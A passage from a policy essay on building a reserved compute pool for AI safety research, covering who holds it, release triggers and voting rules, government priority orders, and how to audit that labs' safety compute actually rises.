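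Safety researchers could hold similar tokens for Isambard-AI. When they activated a token, the operator would hold back new ordinary jobs and ask users to save their work. Many shared supercomputers limit each job to a day or two, so most of the chips would become free within that time even if no running jobs were interrupted. Moving large models and data onto the machine, or getting a lab's permission to run its model there, could take longer.

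Some programmes already have rules for emergencies. The US Department of Energy has usually given about 60 percent of the time on its largest open-science supercomputers to projects chosen in a yearly competition. Up to 30 percent goes to the department's own priorities, which can include national emergencies, and the computing centres' directors award the remaining 10 percent at their discretion. Ten percent of Frontier, which has about 37,600 GPUs, would provide roughly 16 million GPU-hours in six months, though on chips released in 2021. EuroHPC's access rules also allow for emergencies. None of these rules appears to list dangerous AI as an emergency, and Britain's priority rule favours the AI Security Institute but does not describe a crisis in which the institute's share would grow.

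The COVID-19 pandemic showed how quickly owners of compute can cooperate when they agree on the danger. In March 2020, the White House, the Department of Energy and IBM started a consortium that offered free time on public and private supercomputers for research on the virus. Experts reviewed proposals within days, and the consortium eventually supported more than 100 projects. Participation was voluntary, and few of the owners had a commercial reason to withhold compute. In a crunch time for AI safety, the companies with the most chips would have such a reason because they would be racing each other, and people might still disagree about whether there was an emergency.

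In October 2021, a White House science council published a blueprint for a permanent National Strategic Computing Reserve. Computer owners and experts would agree on roles and procedures before an emergency, somewhat as airlines do in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. The government doesn't appear to have built the reserve, but the blueprint is still the closest official plan to a compute reserve, and safety research could be one of its uses.

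### Can a government keep its promise?

There are good reasons to expect a government to be a better custodian than a lab. It is very unlikely to go bankrupt, and it can pay to keep chips ready for years without earning anything from them. It can also make companies comply, including through emergency powers over private compute. An agency with no model to sell gains no revenue by diverting the reserved compute hours, so the temptation that undermined OpenAI's pledge should be weaker.

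But the record so far is mixed. In August 2024, a month after taking office, Britain's Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects: £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, where the previous government had promised the safety institute priority nine months earlier. Ministers said their predecessors had never set the money aside. In June 2025 the Labour government committed up to £750 million to the Edinburgh machine, and it now plans to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. Researchers may end up with more compute than the first plan offered, but a ten-month gap in a reserve could last for most of crunch time.

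American budgets are no more dependable. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of the cut, so the National AI Research Resource kept its sponsor. No custodian could have known that in advance. A government can also sell a physical reserve to pay for something else. In 2015 and 2016, Congress ordered sales from the country's emergency oil stocks to help pay for roads and medical research.

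Buying machines also takes time. Bristol built Isambard-AI in under two years, which is fast for a public project, but xAI says it built a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in 122 days. By the time Isambard-AI fully opened in July 2025, Nvidia was already selling the next generation of chips. If it runs for five years, researchers in 2029 will be using a design about seven years old. A government can partly avoid this by owning a modest cluster for training and tests and contracting for newer chips at private sites.

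Governments may also become less removed from the AI race as AI becomes more powerful. A government that believes a rival country is close to a decisive lead could want the same chips for military AI, code-breaking or its own national lab. The state would then also have a very valuable alternative use for each GPU-hour, and the safety researchers' hours would be easy to take. Ministers already tie safety compute to national goals. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, welcomed Nvidia's pledge as help towards "a distinctly British AI future", in a statement quoted by Times of Oman.

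Governments can make it harder for their successors to take away a compute reserve. The 2022 law that created ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious research, barred ministers from dissolving the agency for ten years. A compute custodian could have the same protection. Ministers still influence ARIA's budget, however, so the custodian should also receive its money at the start. It could then sign long contracts with several providers before the next election. US federal contracts usually let the government cancel for its own convenience and pay only limited costs, so an American version would need either a law that removes that right or a custodian outside the federal government.

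A state probably does more for safety research by securing rights to the labs' and cloud providers' chips than by trying to own enough itself. Only those companies have compute on the scale of Gan's reserves, and they replace their hardware at their own expense. The state's own machines are still useful for training researchers and checking results, and they would be a fallback if a company refused to deliver. The AI Security Institute could use both, since it already tests some frontier models before release, but it would need a stated number of hours instead of a general promise of priority.

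## Who can release the reserve, and who could take it

Even if a reserve states how many hours of compute it holds, it still needs rules for releasing them. The rules should give safety researchers quick access and keep everyone else out. These aims conflict because each extra approval that makes misuse harder also gives someone another chance to delay the researchers.

### From the trigger to the first GPU-hour

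Take the reservation from the earlier examples, 5,000 H100s for six months, or 21.9 million GPU-hours. A release could work like this, with deadlines that are only illustrative:

1. Researchers, the custodian or a government office report that the release condition has occurred.
2. An independent certifier examines the evidence and answers yes or no within 14 days.
3. A panel votes on the release within another 7 days.
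4. The cloud provider hands over 500 chips within 48 hours of the vote and the other 4,500 within 30 days, as it moves ordinary customers off them.
5. If the certifier or the panel misses its deadline, the 500 chips open anyway and stay open until somebody decides.

Researchers would start work by day 23 and have the whole cluster by day 51.

The default in step 5 removes the incentive to stall. If the panel's silence counted as a refusal, someone could block the release just by delaying the decision. But opening the whole reserve by default would let researchers spend $60 million without the panel's approval. Running 500 chips costs about $1 million a month at $2.74 per GPU-hour, which is cheap enough to risk on a false alarm.

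A prepaid claim also needs a release deadline. Researchers would need six months to use 21.9 million chip-hours on 5,000 chips, so if the claim expires at the end of 2030, any hours still in reserve should be released automatically by July of that year.

### Choosing the release condition

| Condition | Who can tell that it has occurred | Likeliest error |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Everyone | Crunch time comes sooner or later than planned |
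| A capability score | Whoever tests the models | The lab keeps its best model out of the tests |
| The speed-up of AI research by AI | The lab, and outsiders it lets in | Measuring takes months, and the result is disputable |
| A declared emergency | Everyone, once officials declare it | Officials wait for visible harm |
| A request from researchers | The researchers | They ask too early, because more compute is always useful |

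A capability score looks attractive because it is a number. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On the forum LessWrong, ptd (2026) proposes in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* that companies commit to giving 25 percent of their compute to safety by a score of 205, and more at higher scores.

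The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs. The score of 205 is based on comparing the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with Chernobyl. The hack, arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, cost $3 billion to $6 billion. At the time, the strongest public model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. Chernobyl cost about $700 billion, roughly 120 to 230 times as much. If the danger doubles every five points, a disaster on that scale is seven or eight doublings above 169, at a score of 203 to 208.

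The five points are the weakest part of the argument. They used to correspond to one doubling of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. A model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, and ptd acknowledges that assuming it is heavily simplifies the matter.

A score of 205 would also open a reserve very late. Gan's crunch time ends when AI beats top experts at virtually everything, which the AI Futures Project's model puts at 210. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, cites a doubling time of roughly seven months for time horizons. At that pace, the reserve would open about seven months before crunch time ends. At twice the pace, it would open about three and a half months before.

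ptd knows that the demand is modest and defends it as one that companies might accept and that would set a precedent. It asks for much less than plans such as those of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, which often hold capability research below 20 percent of compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the rapid progress they expect once AI improves itself, by about a year. A 25 percent minimum for safety might cause no delay, because a lab could take all of it from customers.

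Test scores can understate or overstate a model's abilities. According to a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, a model that seems to lack an ability may show it with different prompts, extra training or better tools, while another may pass only because it has memorised similar tasks. The most accurate tests are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use cheaper ones. The primer suggests leaving a buffer and acting when tests show that a danger is near. For a reserve, that could mean opening at 190, three doublings before 205.

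### When a threshold is nearly crossed

Anthropic already has a threshold that could serve as a release condition. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two tests in the company's July 2026 policy. Capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's work must be a plausible cause of the speedup.

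In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

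Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR then did its own investigation, in which the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

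That same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

Whether an estimated speed-up of 1.9 opens a reserve with a threshold of 2 depends on the standard of proof. If the certifier's best estimate must reach 2, the reserve stays closed. If the certifier must be 95 percent confident that the speed-up has reached 2, the reserve could stay closed for a long time. If the lab must prove that the speed-up is below 2 to keep the reserve closed, the reserve opens, because the interval around the estimate extends to 2.8. The parties should write one of these rules into the contract before anyone knows the estimate.

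Speed is also a problem, because eleven weeks is a seventh of an 18-month crunch time and far longer than the 14 days in the procedure above. Asking the lab's employees would be quicker, but METR (2026) judged in May that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

A certifier who works inside the lab could answer a release request sooner because they would already know the data. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and Anthropic, which he leads, has begun working with some. But the lab could end an evaluator's access, so the contract should treat that loss as a reason to release the reserve.

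A lab's secrets need not prevent certification. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a fair concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions. A custodian mainly needs a yes-or-no answer, so a lab can keep the evidence confidential as long as the lab has no power over the verdict.

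### Reallocating compute past a threshold

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. IFP responds with a broader proposal, which is to identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Once a company passes a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff out of that research. The company could use them to serve customers and develop new applications, or for work that makes further automation safer, including work on society's resilience.

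IFP hopes that concrete thresholds will help people who disagree about the future to agree on a rule. Someone who doubts that AI will ever automate research gives up little by accepting a duty that applies only if it does. But IFP has not set the thresholds or specified how much compute should go to safety. A company could move everything to paying customers and still comply with the proposal. A reserve would complement the proposal by guaranteeing safety researchers a fixed number of hours of compute once a company passed the threshold.

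IFP also wants policies that don't systematically disadvantage cautious companies. A reserve that opens when a lab's own model reaches a given score disadvantages them, because the lab that tests most thoroughly will give up its compute first. The contract could instead open the reserve when any frontier lab's model reaches that score.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that companies should start slowing development as soon as possible. On that view, a custodian still waiting for a threshold is wasting time, and METR's findings make this hard to dismiss. A declared emergency would probably come even later, since officials tend to act after harm is visible. Researchers' requests are the fastest trigger, so they could release a small part of the reserve each month. The rest would stay locked until a certifier acts or, failing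 that, until a fixed date.

### Opening early, late or never

A rough calculation shows how much less the reserve achieves if it is released at a bad time. It uses the change in danger over time from Gan's 18-month scenario and assumes that each hour of research during crunch time removes the same fraction of the remaining danger. It also assumes, for illustration, that an hour used before crunch time is worth a third as much, because weaker AI systems do the research. The last column gives each result as the equivalent number of hours used at the start of crunch time.

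| Release | Hours researchers use | Equivalent hours at the start |
|---|---|---|
| On time, in month 6 | 21.9 million | About 20 million |
| Early, a year before crunch time | 21.9 million | About 7 million |
| Late, in month 15 | 11 million | About 6 million |
| Missed | 0 | 0 |

The late release loses half the hours because only three months remain, and most of the rest come after much of the danger has passed. The reserve could miss all of crunch time if the lab kept its best model out of the tests and the certifier spent months asking for data. Early release does better than late release in this example, and still would as long as an early hour was worth more than about a quarter of a crunch-time hour.

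The custodian will usually have to decide without knowing whether crunch time has begun. If it opens the reserve now, researchers get the equivalent of 20 million hours if crunch time has begun and 7 million if it hasn't. If it waits for certainty, they get 6 million if crunch time has begun and 20 million if it hasn't. Opening now gives researchers more on average once the probability that crunch time has begun exceeds about 48 percent. If an early hour is worth only a tenth of a later one, that threshold rises to about 56 percent. "More likely than not" is therefore a sensible standard of proof, and requiring near certainty would usually mean opening the reserve too late.

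### One key-holder or a vote of five

A single key-holder can open the reserve in an hour. But that person can also block a justified release alone, and a lab that wants the compute has to win over only one person. If release instead needs m approvals from a panel of n members, then n − m + 1 refusals block it, and m captured members (those who secretly act for someone else) can misuse the reserve.

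Under a three-of-five rule, three refusals block a release and three captured members can misuse the reserve, so two captured members can do neither without a third member. The table assumes that each member independently has a 20 percent chance of refusing a justified release and a 10 percent chance of being captured.

| Approvals needed | Refusals that block | Captured members who can misuse | Chance of a wrongful block | Chance of misuse |
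|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 6% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 26% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 67% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of five members to approve a release makes both misuse and the blocking of justified releases less likely than relying on a single key-holder. Requiring all five would make misuse almost impossible but would block two out of three justified releases. An absent member has the same effect as one who refuses, so every member needs a deputy.

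The low figures for a three-of-five vote depend on members failing independently. If the lab appoints two members and a third hopes to work there, the lab may control the vote from the start. All five could also make the same mistake if they get their information from one source, such as a lab that redacts what it shows them. A better panel might include one member chosen by the lab, two chosen by safety researchers, one chosen by a government, and a retired judge.

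The panel can also require more approvals for decisions where a mistake would do more harm. Opening the reserve too early wastes some compute, but selling it to a frontier lab would use it against its purpose. Two approvals could be enough to give named researchers their first 500 chips and three to open the rest, while any sale, cancellation or change to the definitions would need all five.

### When both sides want to cancel

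An honest panel might still sell the hours back to the lab. In the earlier buy-back example, the hours were worth $300 million to the lab at crunch time. If the custodian thinks it could do as much good with $150 million in cash, a payment of $225 million leaves each side $75 million better off by its own estimate. Nobody breaks the contract, and no court has a reason to intervene. The sale hurts the people the safety research would have protected, and they have no say in it.

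A lab can promise a reserve without much worry if it expects it can buy the compute back later at a price that deters it only slightly.

The lab and the custodian could agree to delete a ban on buy-backs, so the ban holds only if a third party can enforce it or if the custodian's legal duties make such a sale unlawful.

An outside beneficiary, such as a research institute that must consent to any change, makes it more expensive for the lab to buy the reserved hours. Suppose the lab values the hours at $300 million and the custodian wants $150 million to release them. If the institute wants at least $200 million to give them up, the total is $350 million and the lab won't buy. If the institute would accept $100 million, the total is $250 million and the lab can buy. At crunch time, a lab may value the hours at billions and could afford to pay both parties even at the higher price.

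Requiring another party's consent to change the reserve is most useful when no offer from the lab can lawfully sway that party, however valuable the reserved hours become. The party could be a judge, or the state official who supervises charities, with a duty to consider only whether the change serves the reserve's purpose. The drawback is that a judge may take months to approve a sensible change, or may refuse it out of caution.

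Rigid rules also have a drawback if the reserve proves useless, for instance because researchers need newer chips or can't get access to the lab's models. Suppose the hours are worth $500 million to society if safety researchers can use them, nothing if they can't, and $300 million to the lab either way. Suppose also that the lab's $300 million counts as a gain to society, which overstates the gain if the lab uses the hours to build more dangerous models. If the parties can cancel, the lab always gets the hours and the gain is $300 million. If nobody can cancel, the average gain is $500 million times the chance that the reserve is useful. Rigid rules are therefore better if that chance is above 60 percent.

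Nobody can measure the $500 million, so the comparison matters more than the exact figure. Gan finds that early commitment usually costs little, but this assumes that researchers can use the hours. A narrow exception would reduce the loss. If the outside official agreed that safety researchers had no use for the hours, the custodian could sell them to anyone except a frontier lab and spend the money on other safety work.

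### The lab and the data-centre operator

If the hours run on the lab's own machines, the lab can block researchers' access whatever the panel decides, or declare that its own training run is safety research. It can also change the release condition if the contract refers to "the threshold in the lab's current safety policy", because the lab writes that policy. A July 2026 Future of Life Institute report, described in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models became more powerful. The contract should copy the threshold as worded on the day of signing and exclude later versions of the policy.

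The lab would find it harder to take reserved hours quietly if it had to account for all its compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job and publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks, with an outside auditor checking the figures. A custodian could then object within weeks instead of learning about the diversion from former employees a year later.

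If the reserve is at an outside data centre, the operator's engineers control the machines and the power supply. An operator that openly gave the chips to another customer would owe damages, but it could instead announce two weeks of urgent maintenance. With 5,000 chips, that would remove 1.7 million GPU-hours, or 8 percent of the reserve. The contract should therefore count all downtime as missing hours unless the custodian approved it in advance. An operator that earns most of its revenue from one frontier lab also has a reason to please that lab, so the custodian should check who the operator's customers are.

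### Government priority orders

A government can displace the reserve even if the lab and the operator both want to honour it. In the United States, the main tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I of the 1950 Act lets the President require companies to accept and prioritise federal contracts for materials and services when this is necessary for national defence. Computing time probably counts as a service.

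The President can't use the Act to seize the chips themselves. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the original law included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953. Under a priority order, the operator keeps its chips and gets paid, but it must serve the government before its other customers. Researchers who lose their place in the queue are hardly better off than if the government had seized the chips.

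This happened to Horizon Therapeutics during the COVID-19 pandemic. The company had reserved production slots at the contract manufacturer Catalent for Tepezza, then the only approved drug for thyroid eye disease. In December 2020, Horizon announced that the US government had used the Act to prioritize COVID-19 vaccines at Catalent, and that "previously guaranteed and contracted" slots were cancelled as a result. CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption* reports that about 2,000 patients may have gone without Tepezza for more than four months.

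The government had a strong reason to put vaccines first, and one of the drug's developers called the decision understandable. Still, the case shows that a guaranteed slot offers little protection against a priority order. If a similar order took the reserve's 5,000 chips for four of its six months, researchers would lose 14.6 million GPU-hours. An operator with many customers may also be able to choose whose work to displace, and it would probably pick a small research institute before its largest client.

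The custodian might not be able to collect damages either. Section 707 of the Act protects companies from liability when they break a contract to obey such an order. The law firm Haynes Boone notes that this protection does not expire with the rest of the Act. The custodian's contract should therefore define any repayment as a refund for undelivered hours, owed regardless of fault, because a court could treat a penalty as liability that section 707 excludes.

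Most of the Act's other powers expire unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension from 30 January to 30 September 2026. A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031, but by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill.

The evidence that the Act is still in force in late 2026 is indirect but fairly strong. EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reports that the President invoked it on 22 October, three weeks after it was due to expire. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), published the same day, describes new money under the Act for a gas pipeline. Both cases involve financial support rather than priority orders, but the two powers expire together, so the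 power to issue orders is probably still in force too.

A future lapse of the Act would give a reserve little protection. Congress let the Act lapse for about two months in late 2025, and agencies could not issue new priority contracts until it was restored. Haynes Boone thinks they could arguably still place priority orders under contracts they had already signed. The House bill would limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That would restrict the power, but the President can declare a national emergency himself.

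A custodian can reduce the risk by keeping part of the reserve in another country, with an operator that has no US parent company. It can also ask the operator to divide any lost capacity among customers in proportion to their shares, so that an order for a tenth of the data centre takes only a tenth of the reserve.

The US government could also use the Act to help the researchers. If the President decided that safety research was necessary for national defence, an agency could place its own priority order for the compute, and the operator would have to serve the researchers before its commercial customers, including frontier labs. But US regulations have two priority levels, and an urgent military programme at the higher level would still come first.

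## Checking that the reserve is delivered and adds to safety research

A custodian that has kept other people from taking the reserve still has to check separately that the promised hours exist, that safety researchers receive them, and that the lab's total safety compute rises. A lab could own every promised chip and deliver every hour on time, yet do no more safety research than before because it had cut its ordinary safety budget by the same amount.

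### Counting the hours

To confirm that 5,000 promised H100s exist, the custodian needs their serial numbers and a visit to the site. It also needs to see the provider's other contracts, in case another customer has a claim on the same chips. If the lab promised a share of its compute, somebody also has to count everything else the lab uses, because a reserve of 50,000 chips is 5 percent of a million chips but only 3.3 percent of 1.5 million.

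Delivery is easier to check, because researchers can keep their own record of every job and compare it with the provider's bill. They are most likely to disagree with the provider about idle time. Dean and Larsen count chips as idle when they are switched off or unused, including spares, broken chips and new racks that haven't started work. In their example of a lab's accounts, 7 percent of compute is idle. At that rate, 5,000 chips provide 20.4 million working chip-hours in six months instead of 21.9 million. The provider should owe the institute any of the missing 1.5 million chip-hours lost to the provider's own downtime, but the institute should forfeit those lost because it had no job ready to run.

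### One week at Anthropic

To find out whether total safety compute rose, the custodian needs a figure for the whole lab, and labs rarely publish one. Anthropic published one on 17 September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its compute. Anthropic included compute because it considers it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic discussed reserving resources for safety work as one use for such figures.

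From 13 to 20 July 2026, an estimated 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers the figure conservative because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs safety classifiers (models that screen for misuse). For research done by AI systems, the safety share was about 12 percent. This is mildly encouraging for crunch time, when AI would do most of the research, provided the share doesn't fall as AI does more research.

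The 6 percent is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. By Gan's figures, 73 percent of Anthropic's compute did not serve paying customers. If all of that went to research, 6 percent of it would be about 4.4 percent of the lab's total. The safety share can also rise without safety researchers getting any more compute. If a lab took half its research compute away from capability research and used it to serve customers, the safety share would double to 12 percent.

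A week is also a very short sample. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute every week and all research together normally uses 100. A large training run that raised the total to 120 would cut the safety share from 6 percent to 5 percent while it ran. Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes and says that safety research often needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share doesn't measure the company's overall effort on safety.

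The figure would be much higher if it included monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports a 20 percent overhead for OpenAI's monitoring. At that rate, a lab that monitored work taking 30 percent of its compute would use another 6 percent of its compute for monitoring. If the lab also devoted 6 percent to safety research, counting that monitoring as research would double the reported share without adding any research. Monitoring is valuable, but a custodian who wants more research has to count it separately.

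### From a job log to a published figure

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a way to produce such figures regularly and have outsiders check them, which it calls verified compute allocation disclosures. To see how the procedure works, suppose a safety researcher uses 2,000 H100s for 48 hours to test a model for deception, which takes 96,000 GPU-hours.

The lab's system first logs the job. Dean and Larsen want each research entry to record the job's owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the datasets. The entry also links to any jobs or AI agents that the job started and, if an agent launched the job, to that agent. These links will be more useful as AI systems start more of the work.

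People and AI classifiers then decide whether the job counts as capability research. The boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect rule. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would therefore rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI.

Next, the lab converts all its hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. If the lab converted hours using September 2026 rents, the same job on B200s would count as about 198,000 hours instead of 96,000. Without conversion, a lab that gave safety researchers 50,000 H100s and kept 950,000 B200s for everything else could report a safety share of 5 percent, although the converted share is about 2.5 percent.

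The lab adds up the categories, estimates its idle compute and publishes the result. The report also gives the conversion rates, the estimated error, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the lab classed as something other than capability research. The lab picks these projects at random, with those that use more compute more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute in that category were misclassified, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project 96 percent of the time. If only a fiftieth were misclassified, the chance would be 45 percent, so small errors might take several reports to find.

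An outside auditor then verifies the report. Lifland divides this into two tasks: checking that the compute the auditors can see matches the published split, and checking that the lab has no other compute. The second task matters for a reserve because leaving chips out of the total makes every reported share too high.

Dean and Larsen published quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and say they are not very confident in any single detail. They would first add the reports to the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to documents that carry real legal liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures much more carefully themselves. Anthropic began making such disclosures in October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. US investors can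 sue over false statements in these documents only if the statements are material, and a court might decide that a few percentage points of safety compute don't matter to investors. The custodian should therefore also have the lab guarantee the figures' accuracy in the reserve contract.

The auditor also needs the right to say when something is missing. METR had that right at Anthropic, and could also say whether any of its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A compute audit should need fewer redactions, since a lab can publish how it divides its compute overall without revealing what its experiments found.

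### A 5 percent reserve and a 6 percent error

Dean and Larsen consider the basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure to slow down would have strong reasons to misreport. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even for such a company. For a small reserve, the range of possible true values depends heavily on whether that means 6 percent of the lab's total compute or 6 percent of the figure being checked, and the table shows the range under each reading. From here on, all shares are of the lab's total compute.

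| Reported safety share | If the error is 6 percent of all compute | If the error is 6 percent of the reported share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–11% | 4.7–5.3% |
| 7% | 1–13% | 6.6–7.4% |
| 11% | 5–17% | 10.3–11.7% |
| 25% | 19–31% | 23.5–26.5% |

The 6 percent error seems more likely to mean 6 percent of all compute, since the proposal is mainly about limiting capability research across a whole company. In that case, the error would be larger than a 5 percent reserve. For a lab with a million chips, the error would be 60,000 chips and the reserve 50,000. An auditor who reported a safety share of 11 percent couldn't rule out that the lab was still below 6 percent.

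The proposed audits are much better at checking large changes than small ones. In Dean and Larsen's example of a lab that slows down, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute, a drop of 45 points, which is more than seven times the audits' error. Other research rises from 4 to 11 percent, and that 7-point change is barely larger than the error. The 25 percent for safety that ptd proposes would also be large enough to check, because even the bottom of the error range is 19 percent. A larger commitment is harder to get from a lab, but outsiders can check it much more easily.

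Repeating the audit with the same method helps somewhat. If the auditor overstates safety compute by two points every time, a rise from 6 to 7 percent is measured as a rise from 8 to 9, so the one-point change is still correct. But the lab has more reason to count borderline work as safety research once it has made a promise, so the error may not stay the same.

Measuring the reserve itself doesn't require a company-wide audit. If an outside institute receives the hours, its own records show the amount quite precisely. The lab's other safety work is harder to measure.

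### When a reserve replaces other safety work

The additionality of a reserve is how much it raises total safety compute above what the lab would have used anyway. Suppose a lab uses 6 percent of its compute for safety and creates a reserve of another 5 percent. If the lab cuts its ordinary safety work to 2 percent when the reserve opens, the total is 7 percent, so the reserve has added only 1 percentage point.

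With a million chips, safety researchers receive 50,000 from the reserve but lose 40,000 elsewhere, for a net gain of 10,000. The custodian's records would still show full delivery. If a donor paid $2.74 for each reserved hour, each additional hour of safety research cost $13.70.

This can happen easily because a lab's teams share the same chips, which Anthropic calls "a single, fungible pool" in the filing that Gan quotes. As soon as the reserve provides some hours, a manager can move others out of ordinary safety work, even in good faith. If two safety teams ask for chips and one has just received 50,000, giving the next batch to somebody else looks reasonable.

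The pool isn't completely fungible, though. In the same filing, the company warns that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that doesn't suit them. Chips reserved for interpretability experiments can't support every kind of safety work, and a lab that takes them from a safety team may have trouble finding another use for them. But most safety research runs on the same machines as other research, so this does little to protect the reserve from being diverted.

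The lab could also cut its ordinary safety work years before the reserve opens. Suppose its compute stays at 100 units a year, and it lowers the share for ordinary safety work from 6 to 4 percent as soon as it announces the reserve. After three years, safety researchers have lost 6 units. The reserve then provides 5 percent of the lab's compute for six months, or 2.5 units, so the announcement has reduced safety research overall. If the lab's compute instead triples every year, researchers lose 26 units over the three years and the reserve provides 67.5 over its six months. But some of the lost work might be the early research on checking AI systems that makes the reserve useful. Any protection for the ordinary budget should therefore start on the day the lab signs.

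Nobody can observe how much the lab would have devoted to safety research without a reserve. The gain of 1 point assumes that the share would have stayed at 6 percent. If growing danger would have raised it to 10 percent anyway, a total of 7 percent is a shortfall of 3 points. If competition would have pushed it down to 3 percent, the same total is a gain of 4 points. A contract therefore has to compare the lab's share with an agreed level.

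### Protecting the total

A floor on safety research's share of compute is the most direct protection. The lab in the example could promise that safety research, including the reserve, will take at least 11 percent of its compute (the old 6 percent plus the new 5). If it then cut ordinary safety research to 2 percent, it would have to add 4 points of other safety research. The level matters because a floor of 7 percent would permit the cut described above. A floor also requires measuring all of a lab's safety research, and a 6-point error would do the most harm in that measurement.

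Alternatively, the lab could promise to keep its ordinary safety work at a fixed baseline and provide the reserve on top. US federal grants to schools have a similar condition, which generally requires a district to keep state and local spending at 90 percent or more of the previous year's level. But a lab under that rule could still cut safety's share by a tenth every year, which would take it from 6 percent to 3.5 percent in five years.

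A baseline set in chips or hours becomes a smaller share of the lab's compute as the lab grows, as OpenAI's pledge did. Sixty thousand chips are 6 percent of a million but only 2 percent of three million, which would bring the total back to 7 percent. The parties should therefore set the baseline as a share of compute, using at least a year of data because a single week could be unusually high or low.

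If the reserved compute goes to an independent institute, the lab can't use it for experiments its own safety team would have run anyway. But the lab can still cut that team's budget, and other donors may give the institute less because it already has compute.

| Protection | Ordinary safety work | Reserve | Total | What somebody has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 5% | 7% | Reserved hours |
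| Floor of 11 percent | 6% | 5% | 11% | All the lab's compute and all its safety research |
| Baseline of 60,000 chips, lab stays the same size | 6% | 5% | 11% | Ordinary safety research |
| Baseline of 60,000 chips, lab triples in size | 2% | 5% | 7% | Ordinary safety research |
| Outside beneficiary only | 2% | 5%, outside the lab | 7% | Hours the institute receives |

The best arrangement is probably to give the reserve to an outside beneficiary and set a baseline for the lab's own safety teams. The contract could name those teams and let them record the compute hours they receive, as the institute does, to avoid relying on a company-wide audit with a large error. The published disclosures could then be used to find the lab's total compute and check whether the teams were still doing safety research.

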